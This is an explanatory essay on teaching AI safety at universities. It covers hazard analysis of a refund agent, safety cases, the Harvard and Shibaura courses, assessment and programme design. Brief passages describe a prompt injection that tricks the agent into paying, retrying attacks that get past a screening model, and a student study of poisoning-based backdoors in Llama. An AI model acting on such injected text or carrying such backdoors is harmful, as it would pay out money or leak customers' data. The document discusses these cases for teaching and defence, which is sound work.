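Students often want to add "the model hallucinates" or "an attacker tricks the agent" to the list of hazards. The handbook excludes these because they are causes of hazards, and a list of causes written this early will probably miss some. It also bans the word "unsafe" in hazard descriptions, because the hazards are meant to define what unsafe means. The constraint for H-1 is that the service must not pay more than the shop owes. "Limit refunds to £50" is one way to meet that constraint, so it comes later.

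The analyst next examines each command the agent can give. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list four ways a command can be hazardous: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is wrong to do so, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The fourth fits braking better than issuing a refund, where the nearest equivalent is paying twice.

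| Command and fault | What happens | Hazard | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund not given | The agent dismisses a valid claim | H-2 | Every rejected claim, and any claim open for three days, goes to a person |
| Refund wrongly given | An email falsely says that a manager has approved the refund, and the agent believes it | H-1 | The payment software checks the shop's own records |
| Refund too early | The agent pays before the goods come back | H-1 | The payment software waits for the warehouse to scan them |
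| Refund repeated | The agent pays twice | H-1 | The payment software pays each claim number only once |
| Reply wrongly sent | The agent includes another customer's address | H-3 | The agent can open only the records of the customer it is dealing with |

The double payment is a good case for the fourth step. The payment goes through, but the confirmation arrives late, so the agent treats the payment as failed and tries again. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a computer turns off a spacecraft's thruster in mid-air because it has wrongly registered a landing. In both cases an error about what has happened leads to the harmful command, so students should ask what feedback would have corrected the error.

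All the controls in the table work outside the model. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues for such controls using the example of a calendar agent. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. A second model could screen outgoing messages, but it might not recognise what is private. An attacker can also keep trying until an email gets through, much as repeated attempts defeated the audit in the coding exercise.

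Doshi and colleagues instead sort an agent's actions into those that software always blocks, those it requires, those it permits without asking, and those that a person must confirm. The shop could permit refunds of up to £50, with a limit of £2,000 a day in total, and have staff confirm larger ones. If the payment software works and the agent has no other way to pay, automatic refunds cannot cost the shop more than £2,000 a day, whatever the model does.

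Asking a person for approval can be unreliable. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start to approve them out of habit, and the off-switch calculation shows how quickly human answers lose value when people are careless. Extra checks also delay honest customers, so a control that reduces H-1 can make H-2 worse. Students tend to notice this conflict only after they have written down both hazards.

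A language model can help with the paperwork. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), reviewers checked 50 hazardous commands that a model had drafted and judged 39 correct and useful. But the test used an example from the handbook, which the model may have seen in training, and the score doesn't account for hazards the model missed. Students should probably make their own list before they look at a model's.

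### The safety case

A hazard analysis tells the shop what to control. A safety case has to convince someone else that the controls are good enough. For the refund agent, the main claim could be that automatic refunds cannot cost the shop more than £2,000 a day, that at least 99% of valid claims get paid on time, and that customers' details stay private. Each part needs its own evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
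|---|---|
| The payment software enforces the limits | Tests of every rule, including two requests at the same moment, and a list of everything the agent has permission to do |
| The service pays valid claims | A replay of 600 valid past claims |
| Customers' details stay private | Records of what the agent opened while testers tried to trick it |
| Staff catch bad claims | The share they approve when a manager secretly adds false ones |
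| The shop will notice if things change | Daily counts of refunds and complaints, and a named person who can switch the agent off |

If the service pays all 600 past claims correctly, the true failure rate is probably below 0.5%, at the usual 95% confidence, as long as future claims resemble the old ones. This evidence no longer applies once the supplier updates the model, but the tests of the payment software remain valid, which is a strong reason to put the most important limits in that software.

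Formal methods can strengthen the case for such limits. Doshi and colleagues described their calendar agent in Alloy, a modelling language whose software searches every possible sequence of events up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks of private data, but found none once the researchers added rules, and the agent could still do its job. However, they checked only a simplified description of the agent and had yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a working one.

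Some universities already teach this way of working. In the University of York's *AI and Autonomous Systems Safety (AISS)*, a computer science master's module for 2026–27, students are expected to show how to provide "a compelling safety case" for an autonomous system. The module assumes prior knowledge of safety-critical engineering and is assessed entirely by coursework. York also offers it as a £2,250 short course for working engineers, with three days of lectures and group case studies, 15 hours of private study and an optional assessment of about 65 hours. A companion module, *Safety Case Development & Review*, covers how to criticise a safety case. Students need this skill at least as much, because someone who only practises writing compelling arguments may get better at persuading people than at finding faults.

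### Research or practice

A department with room for one course has to decide which of these skills to spend the most time on. The best argument for research is that universities are well placed to check how robust published findings are. A company that needs a safer model next month has little reason to find out whether someone else's result holds for twelve other models. In the case of emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, showed that the original effect was rare in open models, and Li and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, showed how much it depends on the format of the data. Both results change what a reader should conclude from the first paper. Companies also do this kind of work, as Wang and colleagues did at OpenAI. It can also be expensive. Schreiber and Goldstein scored more than a million answers, but a class can check one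 claim on one or two small models.

Research also supplies knowledge that hazard analysis needs. Before 2025, an engineer planning to fine-tune the refund agent on the shop's old emails had no obvious reason to ask whether careless replies in them could make it hostile. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this risk is worth considering but not alarming. Invented bad advice made models broadly misaligned, whereas human-written data did so only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

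The main argument for engineering projects over research projects is that most engineering graduates will build or buy systems rather than publish papers. This is very likely true of master's students, and a department can check its own records of where graduates go. A buyer usually cannot retrain the model, but can decide whether it may issue refunds without human approval. A student could reproduce emergent misalignment in an experiment and still give an agent an unlimited budget. A short term also affects research projects more, because a group that gets an unclear result in week 12 has no time to find out why.

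Still, engineering practice is hard to assess and learn because mistakes can go unnoticed. A student's table of hazards can look complete but omit the most important one without anyone in the class realising, whereas an experiment can prove the student wrong. Methods such as STPA also have a much longer record in aviation than with language models. Case Western's *CSDS 447* partly addresses these problems by asking students to test existing techniques and build a working prototype in the same project.

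For a class of mostly doctoral students, it makes sense to spend most of the practical hours on experiments and a week or two on hazard analysis. Master's students heading for industry should probably spend most of those hours on hazard analysis and a week or two on experiments, including one replication so that they learn how easily a measurement can mislead. Both groups can spend less time on proofs, unless the department has students who want to do theory.

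A mixed class could combine the two by using the refund agent throughout the term. The 13-week plan has no week on hazard analysis, but students could draft a list of hazards in week 1, when they discuss threat models, and revise it as they learn about new failures. In the laboratory, they could fine-tune a small model on invented refund emails, some of which cheat the customer, and test whether it becomes hostile on other subjects or starts to reject valid claims. If it does, the shop would have to rerun its past claims after every round of fine-tuning.

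## Two graduate courses in detail: Harvard and Shibaura

Harvard's students had to run an experiment before they could enrol and kept running experiments until December, while students at the Shibaura Institute of Technology wrote no code. Staff at both universities have published enough detail for another department to copy either course and avoid some of its mistakes.

### Getting into the Harvard course

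Boaz Barak, who also works part-time at OpenAI, first taught Harvard's CS 2881R in autumn 2025, and 274 people filled in an interest form. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, he said he would cap the class size to keep discussion workable and because computing power was limited. Applicants from Harvard and MIT had until 4 August to complete "homework zero", in which they replicated emergent misalignment using code and instructions he supplied. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that the staff chose students by homework score, interest and background.

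The graduate course admitted about 70 students. Roughly half were experienced undergraduates, and Rinberg estimated that perhaps a fifth of the rest were doctoral students, which is about seven, or one for every five undergraduates. Some students already knew the field well. Three undergraduates, Jay, Natalia and Atticus, wrote the first week's notes (*CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*), and Jay was helping to run Harvard's student AI safety group.

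### A week at Harvard

The class met on 13 Thursdays from 3:45 to 6:30 pm. Students read papers beforehand on Perusall, where they could comment on the text and reply to each other. Barak used the comments to find out what had confused them. After the lecture, about four students usually took 15 minutes to present a small experiment on the week's topic.

For the second week, on how language models learn, Harvard's course page suggested an experiment with prompts. Students take a list of 10,000 well-known people and tell a model "You are X" before it answers a set of test questions. Each person $i$ has an adjustable number $P_i$, and the program picks a name with probability

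$$p_i = \frac{e^{P_i}}{\sum_j e^{P_j}}$$

Suppose it picks person $i$ and the model scores $r$, when the average score so far is $b$. A standard reinforcement learning step then adjusts the number for every person $j$:

$$P_j \leftarrow P_j + \eta\,(r-b)\,(\mathbf{1}_{j=i} - p_j)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathbf{1}_{j=i}$ is 1 for the person the program picked and 0 for everyone else. A name that beats the average becomes more likely, and all the others become slightly less likely. This lets students watch reinforcement learning work without changing any of the language model's parameters. The list is far too long for a small group, though, and fifty names would be plenty. Trying each name on the full list once takes 10,000 rounds of testing, and one round is a noisy measure.

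Barak had feared that groups would achieve nothing in the time available, but the experiments pleasantly surprised him. He likes students to present failed attempts, because researchers usually hear only about the finished product. The presentations were voluntary and earned no credit, although they clearly took a lot of work. In future, Rinberg would give credit for them or let them replace the midterm assignment. He would also tell students more clearly what the staff expect.

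The meetings were long but still ran out of time. In the fourth week, students wrote their own model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. The exercise took so much longer than planned that Barak postponed the student experiment and skipped some of his material.

### Projects and what they cost

For the midterm assignment, students reproduced one of five suggested papers and added a small variation, such as a different model or prompt. For the final project, most worked in groups of two to four. They wrote a paper of five to ten pages in the style of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and made a poster. They could extend a replication or attempt open-ended research.

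About two weeks after the staff set the final project, each group had to meet a teaching assistant and post a one-page proposal for the rest of the class. Few students seem to have read each other's proposals, and Rinberg thinks most of the benefit came from having to write something down. He had collected a long list of project ideas, but only about five of the roughly 23 projects came from it.

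Supervision took a lot of staff time. One half-hour meeting with each of the 23 groups adds up to eleven and a half hours. Most groups wanted to see Rinberg, whom he describes as the staff member most concerned about AI safety, so the work was not shared evenly among the four assistants. One student had the impression that a single assistant devised the assignments.

The computing was cheaper than a department might fear. Barak offered about $50 per group for the midterm and $500 per final project, on top of the $40 for homework zero. If all 274 people on the interest form had claimed $40, and 23 groups had claimed the full amount for both projects, the bill would have been $23,610. The real cost must have been much lower, since most students used far less than their allowance. (This leaves out salaries and the OpenAI credits that students also received.)

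Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) describes 19 of the projects. One group studied backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The students fine-tuned 175 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 16 different shares of poisoned examples in the training data. They then estimated the share at which the backdoor worked half the time, as a pharmacologist would estimate the dose of a drug, and got 3.60% (95% confidence interval 3.33% to 3.82%). Near this threshold, identical data produced a backdoor in some runs but not in others, so a single run could have misled them.

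Another group asked five language models to draft civil complaints for people without a lawyer. The models relied on invented case law at rates from 5% to over 30%. A third group did the kind of checking that Rinberg wants universities to do. It tested Anthropic's claim that models can detect and name a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. The students reproduced the effect on a small open model with 20% accuracy, but it broke down easily when they changed the prompt.

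The figures come from the students' own abstracts, and another team would need to confirm them. Not all the projects were typical coursework. One has eight authors, twice the usual maximum.

### What Harvard's students thought

Harvard's official evaluation went to 65 students, and 44 responded. Of these, 35 rated the course overall, and fewer answered most other questions.

| Item | Answers | Course mean (out of 5) | Department mean |
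|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |

Students most often praised the guest speakers, the projects and the choice of readings. Rinberg also sent out an informal questionnaire, which 21 of the 69 students answered. He had ChatGPT summarise the replies and did little filtering himself, so this summary is less reliable than the official report, but he found much the same opinions in both.

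The course scored below its department on only one of the four items, feedback. Nine of the 32 students rated the feedback fair or unsatisfactory. One student wrote that there was "barely any", while another found it thorough and helpful. Their experiences may have differed because they met different assistants.

The staff assigned the final project in early November, and it was due in early December. Students asked for an earlier start, and Rinberg agrees. One student had not planned time for a second team project, because neither project was on the syllabus at the start of term. Students also had to keep track of Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and a separate course website, and nothing was on Canvas, the university's usual platform. Some wanted more time to question the guests, and a few felt that publishing recordings discouraged frank discussion.

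Several students asked for more work. Students worked an average of about 5.5 hours a week outside class. Nobody called the course very difficult, and ten of 32 found it easy or very easy. One had enjoyed homework zero and was surprised that the weekly classes were based entirely on reading. Optional problem sets would probably have suited this group.

Rinberg doubts that the course would have gone as well if it had been an undergraduate course, because it played down grades and relied on students to make sense of loose instructions. But about half of the students were undergraduates, so the selection process probably mattered more than the degree they were taking.

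### Seven mornings at Shibaura

Shibaura, a private science and engineering university, fitted the equivalent of a 14-week course into seven Wednesday mornings, from 9:00 to 12:30. The course was an elective for master's and doctoral students, and exchange students, including undergraduates, could also join. In 2024, the staff divided the 35 students into seven fixed groups.

In Tan and colleagues' plan, each session began with 5 minutes on the day's goals, followed by 100 minutes of lecture or invited talk, with short pauses for students to discuss a question in pairs. After a 10-minute break, the groups spent an hour on a set topic and made a few slides. They then had 30 minutes to present and question each other, and the instructor took 5 minutes to close. With seven groups, each had about four minutes, including questions, so a larger class would need a different arrangement.

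| Week | In class | Between classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, simple models | Reading notes |
| 2 | Neural networks and early generative models; discussion of overfitting and gradient descent | Group reading on generative models and the Transformer |
| 3 | Invited talk on building a Transformer; overview of alignment | Midterm slides |
| 4 | Midterm presentations; invited talk on agent foundations and corrigibility | Group reading on alignment |
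| 5 | Outer and inner alignment; discussion of constitutional AI and model steering | Group reading and discussion |
| 6 | Benchmarks, interpretability tools, governance; invited talk on alignment and agent safety | Final slides and report |
| 7 | Final presentations and questions | Submission of the report |

(Outer alignment means avoiding reward misspecification, and inner alignment means avoiding goal misgeneralisation. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Constitutional AI trains a model with a written list of principles, and steering changes its activations while it runs.)

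Anyone copying the course will have to adapt the standard session, because the weekly plan includes formal group discussions only in weeks 2 and 5, and presentations take up much of weeks 4 and 7. Machine learning takes up the first two weeks, more than a quarter of the course, before students start on alignment.

Attendance counted for 20% of the grade, the midterm presentation for 30%, and the final presentation and report for 50%. Students needed more than 60% for credit, so nobody could pass without the final project. For the midterm, each group chose one kind of failure, such as hallucination, and proposed tests for it and one or two remedies. For the final project, each group took a different topic and prepared a fuller plan, which identified who could be harmed and how, chose tests, set criteria for success and justified a remedy. The report only had to be longer than two pages.

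The students planned these tests but did not run them, so a group could propose a test that would fail in practice and never find out. Tan and colleagues left out programming because the class had mixed backgrounds and they wanted to teach analysis and communication. They also argue that people need these skills to review a product or take part in governance decisions.

### The students who learned nothing

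Of the 35 students, 19 answered an anonymous questionnaire at the end of the course, and 16 of them (84.2%) were satisfied with it. The questionnaire also asked whether they had learned machine-learning fundamentals, the range of AI applications, and how to reason about ethics and safety. On each item, 16 students chose one of the top two answers and two (10.5%) chose "not at all achieved". Only one respondent was dissatisfied with the course, so at least one student who chose "not at all achieved" was not dissatisfied.

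Tan and colleagues attribute the low scores to three problems they also saw in class. A few students arrived knowing hardly any machine learning and struggled to contribute until the third or fourth week. The compressed timetable was tiring, and some students who missed an early session had trouble catching up. Others had expected at least a few small programming exercises. The first two problems would be expected to lower scores for machine-learning fundamentals, but the third fits the comments better than the scores, since students can learn the concepts without programming. With two people in the bottom category, the causes cannot be separated using the survey.

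The planned changes address most of this. Students would prepare for the machine learning material by watching two or three short videos and taking a readiness quiz. The instructor would give demonstrations of five to eight minutes, for example of a prompt injection, with nothing for students to install. Discussions would have rotating roles and checklists, and students would write a one-minute note at the end so that staff could catch confusion early. Tan and colleagues also wanted only one or two invited talks, to free a slot for groups to work through one case from start to finish. They did not plan to spread the course over more weeks, although that would have been the most direct remedy for the tiring timetable.

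### What another department could copy

The two courses handle prerequisites in ways that suit different classes. Harvard filtered its applicants, while Shibaura used two of its seven sessions to teach the background. Harvard's official requirements, which include proofs and information theory, may be stricter than necessary. One student wrote that the course "doesn't use any real math", and others said students needed programming and some research experience. A department could drop the proofs requirement and keep homework zero, the entrance assignment, which tests much more directly the skills students will need for their projects. But an entrance assignment works as a filter only if more people apply than the course can take.

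Shibaura's design needs no computing budget, and staff assess only seven presentations and seven short reports at the end. Tan and colleagues call the model "resource-light", which seems fair, though they don't report how many hours they spent on it. Harvard's projects require a budget and, probably harder to find, assistants who know enough about research to tell a promising idea from a hopeless one.

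Both courses relied on guest lecturers, but students received them differently. In September 2025 Barak expected to teach most of the lectures himself, but Rinberg recalls that most relied heavily on guests. The course page lists ten, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Students at Harvard loved these lectures, whereas some at Shibaura thought three talks in seven sessions were too many, or wanted fewer and deeper ones. The timetable must explain part of the difference, because each talk took up a larger share of the Shibaura course. Barak also tried to choose speakers whose material fitted what the class had already covered, so that they would not just give their standard talk.

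Few instructors know as many researchers as Barak does, but a reader of his mid-term notes replied that speakers in this field often accept invitations from strangers. Rinberg believes a similar course would work with less famous guests. Remote lectures went better than Barak had feared. The students sat together in one room, and he carried the microphone to anyone with a question.

Harvard's students produced data and Shibaura's produced plans, largely because only the Harvard course was designed to include experiments. One Shibaura project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. This is a single case, and the group developed the work further after the course, but it suggests that a test plan can be a reasonable start for research.

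The quality of the Harvard projects depended a lot on how the staff selected the students. The same assignments could go badly with students who had never trained a model. Harvard also provided the guests and the four assistants. A second edition could easily fix the late deadlines and scattered websites, which were not caused by the course design or the students.

Students on both courses asked for more technical work, although Harvard's course was full of experiments and Shibaura's had none. The Harvard students wanted harder lectures and problem sets, while many at Shibaura would have been happy with a short demonstration. A department with one instructor and 35 students of mixed backgrounds could therefore start from Shibaura's timetable and offer Harvard's midterm assignment to any group with a competent programmer. The assignment would cost $50 a group, or $350 for seven groups.

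### Later editions

The course is running again at Harvard in autumn 2026 and now relies more on guests. Barak lists outside speakers for at least four of the first six lectures, up from two on the 2025 course page. Nicholas Carlini, who lectured on attacks in 2025, returned to teach cyber capabilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo spoke on self-improving AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones spoke on economics, which moved from the ninth lecture to the fifth. John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 study of reward model overoptimisation, gave the sixth lecture.

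The class is still mixed, and both second-year undergraduates and master's students helped write the lecture notes. The course also seems to have kept student experiments, since the notes on the economics lecture link to experiment code.

Tan and colleagues report results only for 2024, so their paper does not show whether the videos and demonstrations would help students who start the course knowing little about machine learning.

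## Grading, and measuring what students learn

An instructor can grade a student on how well they do the work, but to evaluate the course, a department needs to know what students can do afterwards that they could not have done without it. Students admitted through an entrance assignment, as at Harvard, could earn top marks even if they learned very little during the term.

### Why replication suited the subject

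Instructors liked replication assignments because they are hard to do but easy to check. A student who recreates a paper's main figure has to find the data, train the models and fix whatever breaks, which can take weeks. A marker can compare the new figure with the published one in minutes. In late 2025, Harvard's head teaching assistant thought the midterm's small required variation was enough to stop students from simply running a coding agent on the published code, but he expected that better tools might soon make the midterm too easy.

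*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents reproduced published research far better than they could two years before. A correct figure is therefore weak evidence that the student understands the experiment, but still good evidence that the published result holds up.

### What agents still get wrong

Kirgis and colleagues also tested agents on a harder task. They gave the central research question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked the papers' authors to review the results as conference referees. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model and further credits for computing. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The researchers patched one software bug, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle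 on their own. The reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The main faults were in the agents' decisions. Their first ideas were reasonable and close to what the authors had tried, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unused.

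An instructor can grade these decisions directly by asking why the student chose the dataset, what result would have changed the plan, and what the student did when the first test failed. Students who leave such choices to an AI agent will probably hand in working code but a weak argument.

Two papers are weak evidence for a grading policy, though. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the core team, as they disclose in the paper, were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults, but stronger models have come out since. The reviewers also applied the standard of a leading conference, and a paper that scores 2 out of 6 there might get a decent mark in a master's class. Before setting an assignment, an instructor should therefore give it to a current agent and grade the result.

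### Course rules on AI tools

Harvard encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could, and expected more ambitious projects in return. Chirikov (2026), in *How Instructors Regulate AI in College*, used a language model to analyse the AI rules in 31,692 syllabi from a large public university in Texas, covering 2021 to 2025. The share of syllabi that asked students to attribute their use of AI rose from 1% in early 2023 to 29% by the end of 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026). The rules also came to depend on the task. Among policies that mentioned each task, the share that banned AI for it was 79% for drafting or revising, 65% for reasoning and problem-solving, 20% for coding and 17% for editing.

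Under most of these rules, a student could give an agent the coding in a replication but not the thinking. This division fits the agents' strengths and weaknesses, but it is hard to enforce on work done at home. The sample may contain few graduate courses, because the Texas law requiring universities to post syllabi covers undergraduate courses.

Chaback, Katz and Gerhardt (2026), in *When Can AI be Used Anyway?*, interviewed 169 engineering instructors, 51 of whom taught graduate courses, at 18 American universities. They counted 120 policies that allowed AI for some work, 30 that banned it and 5 that allowed it for everything. Help with syntax and debugging was the most commonly permitted use, allowed by 98 of the 120 policies that permitted AI for some work.

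Many courses rely on students to disclose their use of AI. Instructors interviewed for *Editrail* (2026) said that advanced courses required this instead of banning AI, but that students were not always open about what they had used. Putting the rule in writing probably helps. *From Caution to Adoption* cites a survey in which 41% of students said they knew when to use AI because of syllabus guidance.

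Grade data suggest that unsupervised work has become a less informative measure of what students learn. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026), Chirikov compared grades in 319 courses at a Texas university before and after the release of ChatGPT. He estimates that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in a course with none. Such tasks made up 24% of the average course, so the implied rise there is about 3 points. The effect was small and statistically insignificant in courses where homework counted for little, and 16 points larger where it counted for more. If students had learned more, grades should also have risen in courses that relied on supervised exams.

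However, the study has no separate measure of skill. Nearly all of its evidence concerns writing, because coding made up only about 1% of tasks in the average course. The study also makes it harder to interpret research cited by Chaback and colleagues, in which students got higher grades in courses with an AI policy, but lower grades where the policy added detection software or required students to disclose AI use. Those differences could reflect how much work the AI did.

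### Four other kinds of assessment

In an oral defence, students answer questions about their own work without help. An examiner might ask what would happen to the result if the judge model wrongly flagged one harmless answer in twenty. Examining 35 students for fifteen minutes each takes almost nine hours. In a group project, each member needs separate questions, or the best-prepared student will answer for everyone. In Chirikov's data, courses with more oral presentations saw no comparable rise in grades. This only mildly supports oral exams, since students can rehearse a presentation. A defence can also penalise students who are nervous or working in a second language, so the questions should have short answers.

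For a critique, the instructor gives students a report on a flawed evaluation and asks what is wrong with it. An AI can already do much of this. The automatic reviewers in the Kirgis experiment raised many of the experts' objections, but mixed the most damaging ones with numerous minor concerns. A good assignment therefore asks only for the most important flaw and the smallest experiment that would show whether it changes the conclusion. The instructor should also include a sound report, so that a marker can distinguish students who recognise good work from those who find fault with everything. Kirgis and colleagues could not make this distinction for the automatic reviewers, because both agent papers deserved rejection and the reviewers might have rejected anything.

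Students can also predict a result before they run the experiment. Twelve of Kirgis's collaborators did this, and nine of the eleven who answered one question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. In a class, students would write down a probability $p$ that, say, a model trained on bad medical advice will also give dangerous financial advice. With $o = 1$ if it does and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is

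$$(p-o)^2$$

and lower is better. A student who believes the chance is $q$ expects a score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest at $p = q$, so honesty is the best strategy. At $q = 0.7$, an honest answer has an expected score of 0.21, while claiming certainty has one of 0.30.

Luck can distort the scores. About 35% of the time, a student who correctly gives a 70% probability on each of ten separate questions will do no better than someone who always says 50%. Most of the marks should therefore go to the students' reasons, which they write in class before anyone sees the data.

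A written risk analysis is closest to what many graduates will do at work, but language models write such documents fluently, so it makes sense to pair it with a short defence. An instructor with 35 students could add one supervised critique and keep replication as ungraded practice or as the first step of a project.

### A sample rubric

At Shibaura, Tan and colleagues graded the final project on the clarity of the risk analysis, the suitability of the tests, the quality of evidence and argument, and communication. The rubric below adapts these criteria to a plan for the refund agent, with suggested weights. It replaces the mark for communication with one for a defence, because a language model can make almost any report read well.

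| Criterion | Points | Full marks | Half marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 30 | Names harmful states of the whole refund service, who would suffer, and what could cause each one | Lists plausible failures of the model, but not whom they would harm |
| Choice of tests | 30 | Matches a test to each hazard and sets the pass mark in advance | Proposes relevant tests without a pass mark |
| Evidence and argument | 20 | Justifies the number of test cases and says what the tests would miss | Gives a number of cases without a reason |
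| Defence | 20 | Revises the plan correctly when the examiner changes a fact, such as letting the agent edit customers' addresses | Explains the plan but cannot adapt it |

A student who writes that "the model may hallucinate" and proposes to try 100 emails would get at most half marks on the first three rows, however well written the report is. Two markers could test the rubric beforehand by each grading the same five reports. If their totals often differ by more than ten points, the rubric's descriptions are too vague. Students should get the rubric with the assignment, which Harvard's staff did not always manage to do in the first year.

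### Why a survey cannot show learning

End-of-term surveys are useful for finding practical problems, such as a tiring timetable, but they are poor evidence of learning. At Shibaura, 16 of the 19 students who answered were satisfied, but another 16 did not answer, so the share of satisfied students in the whole class could have been anywhere from 46% to 91%. Students who liked a course may also be more willing to answer.

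Even a complete survey would record only what students believe they have learned. A student who has never seen a bad evaluation critiqued in detail may feel able to design a good one. Chirikov similarly worries that inflated grades could lead students to overestimate their skills.

A survey given once also has no baseline, so an instructor cannot tell what students learned in the course from what they already knew. Testing students before and after the course would help, but their scores might rise just because they had taken the test before or had learned the same ideas in another class. To rule this out, an instructor needs a comparison group. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their survey was voluntary, self-reported and given only once, and that they did not quiz students before and after the course or grade the final reports blind. They plan to add tests before and after the course,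 and to grade students' work against a rubric.

### A study that a department could run

Randomised trials are possible inside ordinary courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes one, although it tested AI support for students and not the teaching of AI safety. A safety course could test one of its own units as follows:

1. Before the first class, all students spend 45 minutes on two short evaluation reports, one sound and one flawed, under supervision and without AI tools. They decide whether each report supports its conclusion and name the most serious flaw.
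2. The instructor randomly assigns half the students to four weeks on designing evaluations, and the other half to four weeks on governance.
3. Everyone takes a second test with new reports. Half of each group gets the two versions of the test in the opposite order, in case one is harder.
4. The halves swap topics, so nobody misses anything.
5. Two markers from outside the course grade the tests without knowing who wrote them, or when.

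The main drawback is that the instructor has to teach both units twice. Someone else should write the tests, because an instructor who knows the planted flaws could easily end up teaching them.

The usual effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

If the students who have studied evaluations average 68 on the second test, the others average 60, and the standard deviation is 16, then $d = 0.5$. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

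$$n \approx \frac{16\,(1-\rho^2)}{d^2}$$

students, where $\rho$ is the correlation between first and second test scores. With no first test ($\rho = 0$), an effect of 0.5 requires 64 students per group. With a first test and $\rho = 0.7$, it requires 33, or about two classes the size of Shibaura's. A single class of 35 could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or more, so small departments would have to pool their results.

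Some students will skip classes, and those who attend every class are probably keener to begin with, so the analysis should compare the groups as originally assigned, including absentees. Instructors in the 19-university trial often reported uneven use of the AI support, and one said that some students used it a lot while the rest used it once.

Where a course has many more applicants than places, as Harvard's does, instructors could measure the effect of the whole course by admitting qualified applicants by lottery. They would pay those not selected to take the same tests as the students in September and December, and give them priority for a place the following year.

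## A separate course, modules in existing courses, or a whole degree

Even a course that does well in such a trial teaches only the students who take it, and most AI safety courses are electives. A department that wants to reach more of its students can embed a safety module in an existing technical course or make a safety course compulsory for a whole degree. A few universities have built doctoral programmes around the subject.

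### Current examples

Harvard's course is an elective. New electives often start under a special-topics number, a catalogue number that a department can reuse for different subjects. Carnegie Mellon's Information Networking Institute ran a special-topics course on AI ethics in autumn 2024. Lake Dai, an adjunct professor and venture capitalist, built it around guest speakers, including California's chief technology officer, a Google DeepMind scientist and a physician to the Dalai Lama (Lybrand, 2025, *With Special Topics Course, the INI Brings Artificial Intelligence Ethics into Focus*).

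CSCI 5773, a course on the security of emerging systems, includes a module on alignment. Students spend most of the term on attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection before the instructor, Zhengxiong Li, turns to alignment in week 15. In *AI Alignment, Safety & Secure-by-Design*, Li plans a single session of 140 to 150 minutes.

A module can be even smaller, such as a single lecture and a follow-up discussion. In *Ideas for topics, points, or resources that would be especially valuable*, tae asked an online forum for advice on a lecture of up to 90 minutes for more than 50 new graduate students in AI. The lecture was one of at most ten in a compulsory introduction, and tae could also assign up to four hours of reading for a discussion the following week.

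The University of Chicago's *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026) announced a nine-month degree with a compulsory course on "AI security, safety and governance". Students will also take three other core courses and five electives. If the course gives its three subjects equal time, safety will take up a third of one course in nine, or about 4% of the degree. The first students will start in autumn 2027.

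Doctoral training centres teach far fewer people in much more depth. In these British programmes, a group of students starts together and shares classes alongside individual research. York's centre for safe AI systems, SAINTS, admits about 12 students a year and plans for 60 in all. Students do a significant amount of taught work in the first six months, with group and individual assessments, but do not receive a separate master's degree, according to the University of York's *Frequently asked questions*. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* describes courses covering the technical, legal, ethical and societal sides of the research. Students come from law, philosophy and health sciences as well as computing, and those who cannot program attend a bootcamp first.

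King's College London and Imperial College London run another centre, whose fifth intake had 20 students (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023). The centre's *Training the next generation of experts* describes a particular focus on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit models that people can check. Its graduates may therefore know much more about proving a planner correct than about testing a chatbot.

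### What each form depends on

Suppose a department has 200 graduate students. An elective with 35 places and 13 three-hour meetings gives those 35 students 39 hours each, or 1,365 student-hours in total. A 90-minute lecture in a compulsory introduction reaches all 200 students but provides only 300 student-hours. A compulsory course as long as the elective would provide 7,800, but would need a much larger room or five more classes.

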